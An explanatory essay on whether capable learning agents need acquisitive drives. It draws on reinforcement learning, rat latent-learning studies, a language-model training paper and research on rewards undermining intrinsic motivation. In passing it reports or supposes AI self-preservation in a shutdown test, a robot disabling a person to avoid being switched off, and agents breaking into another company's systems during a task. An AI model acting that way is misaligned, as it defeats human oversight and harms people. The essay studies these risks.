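# Whether learning agents need acquisitive drives, and what research on intrinsic motivation implies

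## What "needing a drive" could mean

A learning agent is anything that changes its behaviour in response to experience, such as a rat in a maze, a child, or a program that gets better at chess. Psychologists and computer scientists have long asked what makes such agents learn. Some of their answers appeal to drives, which are lasting motives, such as hunger, that push an agent towards a certain kind of thing in many situations.

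Some researchers hold that a capable learner must have an acquisitive drive, a drive to get more of something (reward, information, resources or control) that no amount satisfies. If they are right, intelligence may come with power-seeking, which means acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) would then have to contain power-seeking in every capable system. If they are wrong, the tendency depends on how engineers design and train each system, and engineers may be able to leave it out.

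Much of the disagreement arises because "need" is ambiguous. It can refer to what engineers must do to train a system or to what the system wants after training. Telling the two apart takes a little knowledge of how machines learn.

### Two ways to train a machine

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. Suppose a small office robot moves along a corridor of three squares: desk, hallway, kitchen. The square it stands on is the state. At each step it can take one of two actions, left or right, though a wall blocks it from moving left of the desk. Its designers want coffee, so the training program gives a reward of 1 when the robot reaches the kitchen, which ends the run, and 0 at every other step. A reward here is only a number that the training algorithm uses to make some behaviour more likely. The robot's policy is the rule by which it picks an action in each state.

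The algorithm looks for the policy that earns the largest discounted sum of rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a robot that goes straight from desk to kitchen collects 0 and then 1, so G = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. A robot that bumps into the wall first gets the same coffee one step later. It collects 0, 0 and 1, so G = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81.

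At first the robot moves at random. Whenever it reaches the kitchen, the algorithm adjusts the policy to make the moves that led there more likely. Many systems also learn a value function, an estimate of the discounted reward still to come (in this corridor, 0.9 at the desk and 1 in the hallway). Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, explained in a 2025 podcast interview (Patel, *Richard Sutton*) how a chess program uses such an estimate. When the program captures a piece, its estimate of winning rises, and that rise reinforces the capture long before the game is over.

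The other main method, self-supervised learning, uses no reward. Engineers hide or corrupt part of the data and train a network to fill it in from the rest. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, describes the method in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google executive. With text, the hidden part can be the next word. The network gives a probability to every possible word, and training shifts probability towards the word that came next. Video is harder because nobody can write down a useful probability for every possible next frame, so LeCun's systems predict an abstract summary of the scene. In both cases the correction comes from the data, so nobody has to judge whether an action was good.

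Large language models get their broad knowledge by predicting text. Developers then often add reinforcement learning, in which people rate the model's answers or a program checks its code or proofs. This training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

### Four claims in one word

Someone who says that a capable learner "needs" a drive might mean any of these:

1. Training needs a reward signal.
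2. The trained agent must want reward.
3. The trained agent must want information, resources or control as ends in themselves.
4. The trained agent will seek information, resources and control as means, whatever else it wants.

The corridor robot shows that an agent can be trained with reward without wanting reward. After training, its entire policy is a table with two lines: at the desk, go right; in the hallway, go right. The engineers can remove the training program and the reward counter, and the robot will still fetch coffee. If they instead kept the counter and rewired it to reward bumping into the wall, the robot would still go right, whereas an agent that wanted reward and knew about the change would turn left. If the engineers switched training back on, the table would eventually change, but only because the training algorithm had rewritten it.

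The table contains no drive to acquire information, resources or control either. If a side room held a map, a spare battery and the keys to the building, the robot would not go there because of either of the table's two lines.

Some reward-trained agents could still want reward. A much larger system could model its own training, predict what will score well and act accordingly, and training might favour systems that do. The corridor example shows only that inferring "this agent wants reward" from "reward shaped this agent" requires a further premise. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that this premise is usually false, and that trained agents do not aim at reward.

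Seeking things as means is different again. It requires a goal, some ability to plan, and a world in which resources and survival help with most goals (the thesis of instrumental convergence), but no appetite for power. Even experts mix this claim with the claim about ends. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) recounts a test in which researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs, then showed it a company email announcing its shutdown. Geoffrey Hinton, another winner of the 2018 Turing Award, concluded, "They want to survive like we do." That sounds like an instinct, but when the magazine's writer asked him whether the model had a survival instinct, he gave an argument about means: any agent intelligent enough to form subgoals will realise that it needs to survive.

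### Reward, goals and the wish to dominate

*Reward is enough* (2021), by four researchers then at the AI company DeepMind, including Silver, Singh and Sutton, makes the boldest case for reward. It hypothesises that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximise an agent's reward in its environment. To keep its hunger down, a squirrel has to recognise good nuts, handle them, plan where to cache them, remember the places and bluff rivals who might steal them. One simple reward in a complicated world therefore calls for perception, planning, memory and social skill. The paper's practical example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from a reward given only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It worked out openings, tactics and endgames, which earlier researchers had treated as separate problems.

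The claim that reward is enough is weaker than the claim that it is needed. Silver and colleagues argue for need late in the paper, where they consider the alternatives. They write that prediction can help an agent understand its experience but gives it no principle for choosing what to do, and that imitating people tends to keep an agent within what people already do. This seems right in that an agent that acts on purpose must have some way to rank outcomes. But the ranking doesn't have to be acquisitive, since an agent could rank highest the outcome in which it fetches coffee and then stops. Silver and colleagues also argue that the choice of reward hardly matters because many different signals would produce much the same abilities, which counts against the view that intelligence requires one particular drive. In a footnote, they allow the agent's internal reward to differ from the designers'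 goal, as long as it serves that goal.

The paper also describes an agent that earns +1 for every round pebble it collects, with no limit. To do well, the agent might have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles or build a corporation. The paper uses these possibilities to show how much intelligence a trivial reward can demand, but a reader worried about safety will see an agent gathering resources and influence to collect more pebbles.

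Sutton put the point about goals more sharply in 2025, when he told Patel that "having a goal is the essence of intelligence" and that a system without one merely behaves. He did not count next-word prediction as a goal, because the prediction changes nothing in the world. Patel objected that models which had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad surely had the goal of solving the problems. Sutton granted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that learning how the physical world works is a different matter. That concession leaves him with little argument that language models cannot have goals, and his remaining complaint is mostly about how they learn.

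Sutton also sets a fairly low bar for having a goal. Matuschak's *Rich Sutton* summarises a 2016 note in which Sutton treats having a goal as partly dependent on the observer. A system has a goal when seeing it that way is useful for understanding its behaviour. By that standard the corridor robot has a goal, though its table contains no craving. In the interview, Sutton called the reward function "arbitrary" and said that an agent learns its model of the world by observing the consequences of its actions, with reward only a small part of that model. He would add a reward for increasing the agent's understanding of its environment. This is the closest he comes to recommending an acquisitive drive, and he presents it as something a good design should include.

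In the 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. In their view, intelligence helps an agent reach goals but does not supply them. They argued that people associate intelligence with dominance because the two evolved together in primates, but machines have no such history to give them a survival instinct. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, yet they live mostly alone and the females do not seek dominance.

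This is a persuasive argument against dominance as a built-in end, but it doesn't rule out dominance as a means to other ends, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in the online exchange that followed, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee, a person might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables that person. The best policy is to press the button, even though the robot has no built-in instincts. LeCun replied that the robot's interest in self-preservation ends once the coffee arrives, and that nobody competent would leave safeguards out of the objective. In both replies, he accepts that the incentive exists and proposes to manage it. He also said that such subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, or else orangutans would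 dominate. That would be a real rebuttal if it were true, but orangutans are thin evidence for it, because a solitary animal with little to gain from ruling others has no instrumental reason to try.

LeCun does not object to drives in general. The architecture he proposed in 2022 has an "intrinsic cost" module that serves as a set of innate drives, and one critique, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, locates the architecture's main safety difficulty in that module. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, LeCun still said he had "zero concerns", according to Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do" inside badly designed test environments. If he is right,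 the incident is a fair illustration of what Stuart Russell was worried about, because the agents broke into another company's systems while carrying out an assigned task, with no wish to dominate anyone.

### What "intrinsic" means

Psychologists call motivation intrinsic when a person does something for its own sake, such as solving a puzzle for fun. In reinforcement learning, "intrinsic" instead describes where a reward comes from. An intrinsic reward is a number computed from the agent's own learning or situation, such as its error in predicting what it just saw, while an extrinsic reward marks success at a task.

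Suppose the corridor robot also receives a reward of 0.1 for each square it has not visited before. An engineer would call this bonus intrinsic, but a psychologist might call it extrinsic because the robot is rewarded for each new square. Sutton had the engineer's sense in mind when he called a reward for understanding "sort of an intrinsic motivation". LeCun used the word in a third sense in the 2019 debate, where a machine's "intrinsic objective function" is whatever objective its builders put in, as opposed to the laws and schooling that shape people from outside. An experiment on paid volunteers and an experiment on a game-playing program can therefore both be called studies of "intrinsic motivation" and measure quite different things.

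### Appetites that end and appetites that don't

In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?*, Bertrand Russell (1950) contrasted people with the boa constrictor, which eats an adequate meal and sleeps until it needs another. People, he said, also have "infinite" desires: acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and the love of power, the last of which only omnipotence could fully satisfy. He thought the pursuit of knowledge also came mainly from the love of power, which would make curiosity a worrying motive, but he offered no evidence for this. LeCun and Manyika discuss a less worrying kind of curiosity, in which an agent tries actions whose results it cannot yet predict and corrects its model. Infants of about eight months throw toys off their high chairs to see them fall, and within a couple of months they have learned about gravity. This satisfies their curiosity about gravity,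 though they still have many other things to learn about.

Whether a motive has a stopping point matters a lot for safety. A robot that earns a reward of 1 for a single cup of coffee has no use for a spare battery once the cup arrives. If it earns 1 for every cup, forever, another battery, another machine or more control over the office budget can always help. Discounting future rewards does not create a stopping point. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a cup at every step forever is worth a finite total of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10, but every additional cup still adds value.

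A motive with a stopping point can still be dangerous before it reaches that point. In an example from Stuart Russell, a robot with the goal of getting one coffee disables a person to get it. Bertrand Russell said that when food and shelter are very scarce, "there is no limit to the efforts that men will make" to get them.

Needs also recur, and an agent that looks far ahead will provide for them, which is why squirrels cache nuts. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a meal fifty steps away counts for about 0.005 of a meal now; with γ at 0.999, it counts for about 0.95. A patient agent with a small appetite can therefore have good reason to stockpile. Sometimes the stockpiling continues after the reason for it is gone. Bertrand Russell once took in two girls from Estonia who had nearly starved in a famine. Although they had plenty to eat in his house, they spent their free time stealing potatoes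 from neighbouring farms and hoarding them.

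## Learning without reward, in rats and in language models

In the 1940s the psychologist Clark Hull would have said that every learner needs a bodily drive such as hunger or thirst. A rat that has gone without food is in an uncomfortable state of arousal, which Hull called drive, and it becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before that state subsided. The online textbook IntroPsych describes this drive as "something the animal tried to eliminate".

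Hull, in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), turned this idea into a system of eighteen postulates. The one that matters most here concerns reinforcement. When an animal responds to a stimulus and a need shrinks soon afterwards, the stimulus becomes more likely to evoke that response. Sights and sounds that regularly accompany relief acquire the same power, so a rat that always eats in a white box will also learn routes that lead to white boxes. Hull then combined the influences on a learned response in one product:

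E = D × V × K × J × H

E is the strength of the tendency to respond. H, or habit strength, measures past learning and approaches 1 as reinforced trials accumulate. D is drive, V reflects the intensity of the signal, K increases with the weight of the food, and J decreases when the food is delayed. Because the terms multiply, a well-trained rat with no drive does not respond. Since only reinforcement raises H, an animal with no needs should learn nothing.

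Hunger has limits in Hull's theory, though. A meal removes it, and without food it builds for about 59 hours, after which the starving rat weakens. So even if Hull had been right about every animal, he would have shown only that learners need appetites, not that they need unlimited ones.

### Rats that learned before the food came

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett, a psychologist at Berkeley, published the first evidence against the idea that learning requires reward. He ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end of every run. A second group found none for six days and ate in their home cages about two hours after each run; on the seventh day, food appeared in the maze. For a third group, it appeared on the third day. These two groups' errors (turns into dead ends) hardly fell while the maze was empty, but fell steeply in the days after they first found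 food. Blodgett concluded that the rats had already been learning the maze without showing it, and he called this latent learning.

His colleagues Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with more rats and a harder maze of 14 T-junctions. Ormrod (2008), in *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*, describes three groups: one always found food, one never did, and one found it only from day 11 on. The last group improved sharply on day 12, after a single meal in the maze. Over the final week, these rats seemed to make even fewer errors than those fed every day, according to the caption to the error curves in Macmillan's *Latent Learning*. The rats that never found food improved only a little. In another textbook account, Patrick Carroll reports that they made more than 15 errors per trial late in the experiment.

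Tolman argued that the rats had built a map of the maze, and that food changed what they did with it. Ormrod summarizes Tolman's view as holding that reinforcement influences performance, not learning. Similarly, a person may walk past a pharmacy every day for a year without going in, then go straight to it when they come down with a fever. An observer who recorded only visits to the pharmacy would wrongly conclude that the person learned its location that day.

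Monkeys posed a different problem for Hull's theory. In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle made of a pin, a hook and a hasp. The monkeys got no food, water or way out of the cage for opening it, but they worked at it anyway and were good at it after about two weeks. When the experimenters later added food, it tended to disrupt the monkeys' performance, an early hint of what researchers would find when they paid people. Harlow and his colleagues attributed the monkeys' interest in the puzzle to a "manipulation drive".

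That name explains very little, because if every activity an animal takes up without reward reveals a drive to do that activity, no experiment could ever show learning without a drive. The monkeys' behaviour does show, however, that whatever motivated them could fade. In a companion experiment the same year, Harry Harlow gave two monkeys the same puzzle repeatedly through a long day, and their interest in it wore off.

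### What the behaviourists answered

Hull's allies could reply that Blodgett's rats did get rewards. The rats were hungry on every run. At the end of each run, the experimenter took the rat out of a confined space, and it was fed two hours later. On Hull's theory, these rewards could be enough to build a weak habit of taking the correct turns.

Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale offered the best explanation of how errors could fall so suddenly if the habit was weak, which Philip Jensen sets out in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957). During the foodless trials, the correct turn gains slightly more habit strength than the turn into a dead end. Once the rat eats in the maze, the sight of the maze arouses an additional drive for food, and in Hull's equation drive multiplies habit. Suppose habit strength is 0.30 for the correct turn and 0.25 for the wrong one, and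 the product of the other terms is 1. The rat's tendencies to make the two turns then differ by 0.05. Hull assumed that such tendencies fluctuate from moment to moment, so with a gap that small the rat chooses almost at random. If one meal raises the product to 4, the gap grows to 0.20 and errors drop, although the rat has learned nothing new about the turns.

This is a good explanation, and it is partly consistent with Tolman's view. In this account, the rats learn the turns before any food appears in the maze, and food changes how they perform. The remaining disagreement is over whether some smaller reward caused the learning, and whether the rats learned a map or a set of turns.

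The evidence that rats learn a map of a maze by exploring it is mixed. Philip Jensen let hungry rats explore for six hours over two days and then put food in the maze. In an ordinary maze with dead ends, the explorers did better than rats that had spent the same hours in a smaller maze. This advantage disappeared when he blocked off the dead ends during exploration, and also in a maze that had no dead ends and no single correct route. He concluded that the explorers had mostly learned to avoid places where they had been stuck. The experiment with blocked dead ends used only 21 rats, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed. The result from the maze without dead ends is harder for Tolman to explain, because a rat with a map should have benefited from it there.

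Tolman's most striking evidence for maps also looks weaker now. In a 1946 experiment, he and two colleagues blocked the path that rats had learned and offered them 18 others, and the one they chose most often pointed straight at the food. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (2026), a meta-analysis, covers 46 attempts to repeat this result, only a few of which succeeded. Its conclusion is limited to that experiment, and the broader case for maps in animals' heads rests on other evidence.

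Kenneth Spence, who sided with Hull, and Ronald Lippitt devised a clever test of hidden rewards. They used a Y-shaped maze with water at the end of the right arm and food at the end of the left. Their rats had eaten and drunk their fill before every run, so neither food nor water could relieve a need. The rats made two runs to each side every day for a week, and after each run they went to a cage with other rats, which was probably pleasant. Then Spence and Lippitt made some of the rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first run, the hungry rats tended to go left and the thirsty rats right. Company may well have rewarded the running, but it followed runs to both arms equally, so it can't have taught the rats which arm had the food.

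If that result were solid, it would be close to decisive evidence against Hull. But this kind of experiment has the least reliable record. In 1946 Spence and Lippitt reported that rats trained while thirsty, with water on one side and food on the other, did not switch to the food side when they later became hungry. Philip Jensen called the results of such studies "highly contradictory", whereas experiments that let rats explore first had mostly produced consistent results. One interpretation is that a strong need narrows what an animal notices, in which case a drive can interfere with learning.

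Textbooks tend to simplify the latent learning experiments. Robert Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and rejected the claims that these experiments proved reinforcement unnecessary and that behaviourist theories could not account for them. He is right about both, since nobody can remove hunger, relief, company and novelty all at once for a rat in a maze.

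The finding that survives, that rats learn a good deal about a maze where they have never been fed, is the one that matters for acquisitive drives. The rewards that might explain this learning are small and brief. A defender of Hull can count every such satisfaction as a reward, and then no experiment can refute the claim that learning needs reward. But the claim then doesn't show that learning needs an acquisitive drive, because a rat that learned its way around because it liked being lifted out of the maze didn't need an endless desire for anything.

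### Prediction as a cleaner case

Engineers can write down everything that changes a language model's network, so they don't need to guess at hidden satisfactions. In pretraining, the text-prediction stage, the penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. If the model gave it 0.2, the penalty is 1.61. If training raises that probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.69.

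The prediction loss with its sign flipped could be called a reward, though an odd one, because, as Sutton noted, a prediction changes nothing in the world. So the training gives the model no practice at acquiring anything, whether information, resources or control. It can still teach the model to imitate people who want such things, because people wrote the text.

Tolman's distinction between learning and performance fits these models well. A freshly pretrained model may be able to solve a maths problem and yet respond to one by writing five more, because problems often appear in lists in its training text. Developers then use further training to change what the model does with its knowledge.

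Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, looked for latent learning in that later stage. They started from GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and a program gives each a reward, here 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and each wrong answer's is about −0.58. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

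For the unrewarded phase, the researchers set every advantage to 1 and changed nothing else, so the model trained on all its own answers with no information about which were right. They compared four versions of each model on six maths tests. The table gives average scores in per cent, and the model names include their size in billions of parameters (B).

| Model | Before | Unrewarded phase only | Rewarded training only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
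| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without reward and did best with both phases. Xiong and colleagues see this as the same pattern found in Tolman's rats.

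The advantage of using both phases is mostly too small to be reliable. The scores are the best averages each model reached across six tests, and one of those tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so a single problem changes its score by 3.3 points. Llama 8B scored 0.7 points higher with both phases than with rewarded training alone because it solved two more AIME24 problems. On the other five tests combined, it scored slightly lower with both phases.

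The gain from the unrewarded phase alone looks more impressive, particularly for Llama 8B, which went from 9.4% to 22.3%, but that model started far below its published scores. Before this training, it scored 23.0% on GSM8K, a test of school word problems, about half the score of the much smaller Llama 3B. Meta, which makes Llama, published a score of 84.5% for the same 8B model, using a prompt with eight worked examples. On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Meta reported 51.9%, while Xiong and colleagues measured 18.6% on a 500-problem sample. After the unrewarded phase, their Llama 8B scored 64.4% on GSM8K and 26.8% on the MATH sample, still well below what Meta had measured without this training.

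So the model could already do the maths, and answer format is the most likely reason it lost marks. A scoring program can mark a correct solution wrong if it can't find the answer. The Qwen models' training prompts told them to put the final answer in a marked box, but the Llama models' prompts did not. Qwen 7B started at 91.6% on GSM8K, the figure its developers published, and the unrewarded phase had much less effect on it. Its GSM8K score fell to 91.0%. Its average score rose by 3.0 points, 2.2 of which came from solving four more AIME problems.

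The training formula could explain how scores rise without the model learning any new mathematics. When every sampled answer gets the same advantage, the pushes cancel out on average, because raising each answer in proportion to how often it already appears leaves the proportions unchanged. However, the formula also divides each answer's contribution by its length. Each word of a 100-word answer therefore gets ten times the push of a word in a 1,000-word answer, and this difference does not cancel, so the "unrewarded" phase in effect rewards shorter answers. A model that keeps writing after reaching its answer would score better once it learned to stop. This is an inference from the formula, and comparing answer lengths before and after the phase would be an easy way to check it.

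Xiong and colleagues also prove that the unrewarded phase can't make the model worse than a fixed reference model. The proof assumes that the words whose probability has risen most, compared with the reference model, are also the better words, which is most of what they needed to show. The process also can't begin when the reference model is the starting model, as it usually is, because the two give identical probabilities at first and the theorem's formula returns the model unchanged.

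A second set of experiments used models that operate phone and computer screens. On one test of choosing the right type of action, a 3B model improved from 38.3% to 67.3% without reward, compared with 54.7% with reward. A 7B model gained only two points on the same test and lost one point on another. The models had to choose from nine permitted action types, so a small model that had been answering in its own words could gain a lot by keeping to the permitted ones. Again, the model seems to have performed better by using what it had already learned.

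If that is right, the unrewarded phase played the opposite role in the models from the one it played in Tolman's rats. The rats learned during their unrewarded period and showed what they had learned once food was available. The models had already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and the unrewarded phase probably helped them use it. Their developers had also already trained them on ratings of answers, so they were not new to feedback. Pretraining itself is therefore better evidence for learning without reward.

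### A predictor without goals

If prediction teaches so much, perhaps engineers could build AI that only predicts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a system along these lines called "Scientist AI," which only answers questions and has no goals in the world. One part of it generates theories that could explain the available data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, such as how likely a drug is to damage the liver. It weighs many theories by their probability, so its answer should be uncertain where good theories disagree.

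An ordinary language model doesn't meet this description even before reinforcement learning, because it continues text as people would. Given a story about someone pleading for their life, it will write the pleading. Bengio wants a system that treats such a sentence as a fact about the person who wrote it and tries to explain it instead of continuing it. He also proposes using this system, the Scientist AI, to check the actions of more dangerous AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action would cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if that probability was too high.

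Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to build the Scientist AI. In January 2026 he told Fortune that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because of the research. At that point the Scientist AI was still a research programme and had not produced a system that could be compared with the leading models.

Silver and colleagues objected that prediction gives a system no principle for choosing what to do. Bengio considers this an advantage, but other people can supply the principle. Anyone can ask a good enough predictor which action would make them richest, carry out the answer, and ask again. If a program repeats these steps automatically, the program and predictor together form an agent that pursues wealth, even though the predictor itself has no drive to acquire anything.

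The writer Gwern Branwen thinks people will build that loop whatever the risks. His 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to an older version of the idea, but its argument still applies. The argument is partly economic. A system that only advises has to wait for a person to read the advice and act, so a competitor who removes the person will be faster and cheaper. The leading companies now compete to sell agents, which supports his view.

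The other part, about intelligence, bears more directly on whether learning needs a drive. Gwern argues that acting makes a system better at learning and thinking, because it can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and where to look next. Suppose a laboratory wants to know at which of 1,000 doses a drug becomes toxic. A system that chooses its own tests can find out in 10 by starting in the middle and halving the range each time, while one that receives results for randomly picked doses will need more than a thousand on average.

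This is a strong argument against passive prediction as the best way to learn. It doesn't rule out Bengio's proposal, since a Scientist AI could work out which test would be most informative and leave people to decide whether to run it. This would be slower, but it would still avoid most of the extra tests that passive learning requires. The argument also doesn't show that a learning agent needs an acquisitive drive. The system that picks its own doses needs the goal of finding the toxic dose, but it meets that goal after the tenth test, so an eleventh would serve no purpose.

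## When payment weakens people's interest in a task

Harry Harlow's monkeys tended to do worse at their puzzle once food was involved. Two decades later, in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971), the social psychologist Edward Deci asked a similar question about people, such as what happens to a boy's enjoyment of mowing lawns when someone starts paying him for it.

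Most psychologists of the day thought that paying people for a behaviour makes it more common, and that it returns to its old level when the payments stop. Deci predicted that it would fall below the old level. He drew on the psychologist Richard de Charms, who had argued that people want to feel that their actions start with them. Someone who earns a dollar for every puzzle may come to feel that the puzzles are just a way to get dollars.

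### Deci's puzzles and the free-choice measure

*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes Deci's experiments in detail and is frank about their weaknesses. That frankness makes the account more credible, because Richard Ryan has worked with Deci for decades.

In the first experiment, 24 students worked on Soma puzzles, which involve fitting blocks together to match a picture, on three separate days. On the second day, Deci offered one group $1 for each puzzle they solved. On the third, he told that group the budget had run out. He never mentioned money to the other group.

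Partway through each session, the experimenter made an excuse and left the room for eight minutes. The students could carry on with the puzzles, read magazines or do whatever else they liked, while a hidden observer timed how long they spent on the puzzles. Psychologists call this the free-choice measure. They reason that people must like an activity for its own sake if they keep at it when they have other things to do, aren't being paid and nobody seems to be watching. Most later experiments use some version of this measure.

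Between the first day and the third, the paid students' time on the puzzles fell relative to that of the unpaid students. With so few students, the difference was only marginally significant, so chance could quite easily have produced it. Ryan and colleagues think a journal would very likely reject the paper today.

The second experiment was even smaller, with eight students writing headlines for a college newspaper in two teams of four. Deci paid one team 50 cents a headline for three weeks. In the following weeks, the unpaid team kept getting faster, while the paid team hardly improved. Deci took speed as a sign of interest, which is questionable because a bored writer may also hurry. Any other difference between the two teams could also explain the result.

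In the third experiment, Deci gave praise instead of money, and the students who received it kept up their time on the puzzles while the others' time declined. In follow-up experiments in 1972, he found that paying people just for turning up did not weaken their interest. The effect, if there was one, therefore seemed to depend on tying the money to the task rather than on money itself.

### Certificates for drawing

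Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett ran a better test in a nursery school in 1973. They watched the children during free play and picked 51 who were especially keen on drawing with felt-tip pens. An adult then took each child aside to draw for a few minutes. One group knew beforehand that they would get a "good player" certificate for drawing. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise, and a third group got nothing.

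A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out again and observers recorded what the children did. The children who had been promised a certificate for drawing spent about 9% of their time drawing, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had received a surprise certificate.

The children in the surprise group received the same certificate, so simply receiving a prize can't explain the drop. Only the first group had drawn in order to get one.

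The design still doesn't rule out disappointment. Children who had once earned a certificate for drawing may have hoped for another and been discouraged when nobody offered it. The problem is worse in Deci's first experiment, because a student who has just heard that the money is gone might pick up a magazine out of annoyance. Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, mention a similar explanation, that taking away a reward makes the task look worse compared with when it was rewarded. If that is right, the free-choice measure partly reflects a passing mood.

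### How big is the effect?

To compare experiments that use different tasks and timings, researchers convert each result to a common scale called d:

d = (average of the rewarded group − average of the unrewarded group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individuals typically differ from their group's average. Suppose unpaid students spend an average of 240 seconds on puzzles during the free period, paid students spend 180, and the standard deviation is 150. Then d = −60 ÷ 150 = −0.40. If the times follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen unpaid student will spend longer on the puzzles than a randomly chosen paid student about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if payment had no effect.

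*A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 studies and found that three types of reward reduced free-choice behaviour. The effect (d) was about −0.40 for rewards given for working on the task (engagement-contingent), −0.36 for rewards given for finishing it (completion-contingent), and −0.28 for rewards that depended on how well people did (performance-contingent). Praise and other positive feedback increased free-choice behaviour (d about 0.33). Tangible rewards tended to do more harm to children than to college students.

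This review was a rebuttal to Judy Cameron and her coauthors. In 1994, she and David Pierce had concluded from their own meta-analysis that the undermining effect was minimal and of little consequence for schools, and in 1996 she and Robert Eisenberger went further and called it a myth. In *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education* (2001), Deci, Koestner and Ryan called the 1994 analysis seriously flawed and reported finding wrong numbers and miscategorized studies in its data.

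Errors only partly explain why the rival analyses disagreed. In *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation?*, Promberger and Marteau (2013) compared them and traced most of the disagreement to choices about which studies to include and how to group them. The most important choice is whether to include studies of dull tasks. Rewards don't reduce people's persistence on these tasks and sometimes increase it. Cameron's side wanted to include those studies, while Deci's side answered that the question had always been about interesting activities, since people have no interest in dull tasks to lose.

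If rewards had an effect of −0.4 on interesting tasks and +0.2 on dull ones, an even mix of the two would average −0.1, which is close to zero. Both sides could then report their averages correctly. Deci's side better answers whether payment can weaken an existing interest, but Cameron's is probably the better guide for a teacher deciding whether to give out stickers for times tables.

Cameron and her colleagues published another meta-analysis in 2001, in which rewards for good performance either raised intrinsic motivation or made no difference. So Ryan and colleagues are too generous when they write that nobody significantly challenged the 1999 findings.

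A newer analysis, *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?* (Lehtivuori, 2023), draws on 142 randomised laboratory experiments. Its results for free-choice behaviour largely match the 1999 figures. The last column shows the results when experimenters instead asked people how interesting or enjoyable they found the task.

| What people got the reward for | Free choice, 1999 | Free choice, 2023 | Reported interest, 2023 |
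| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working on the task | −0.40 | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| Finishing it | −0.36 | −0.48 | no clear effect |
| Doing it well | −0.28 | −0.24 | +0.11 |
| (Positive feedback instead) | +0.33 | +0.33 | +0.26 |

Surprise rewards and rewards that didn't depend on doing the task had no clear effect on how much people chose to do it afterward, as Lepper's and Deci's early results had suggested.

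The usual interpretation doesn't easily explain the gap between what people did and what they reported. People who earned money for doing puzzles well spend less time on them afterwards, yet on average say they are slightly more interesting. People may be bad at judging their own interest, or too polite to call an experimenter's task boring. Or the free-choice measure may reflect things besides interest, such as annoyance about the money, tiredness from trying harder, or a feeling that the job is done.

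Lehtivuori also used only published, peer-reviewed articles. Journals have tended to prefer studies that find an effect, so the true effects are probably somewhat smaller. Still, the effect is probably real, because it appears in so many randomised experiments and disappears when the reward is unexpected.

In workplaces, the effect is hard to find. Across 42 groups of employees, Lehtivuori found almost no correlation (0.05) between performance pay and intrinsic motivation. Where employees saw the pay mainly as a way to control them, the correlation was −0.10. But these studies only observed people who already had jobs, and those who enjoy their work may also earn bigger bonuses, which would hide any loss of motivation caused by the pay.

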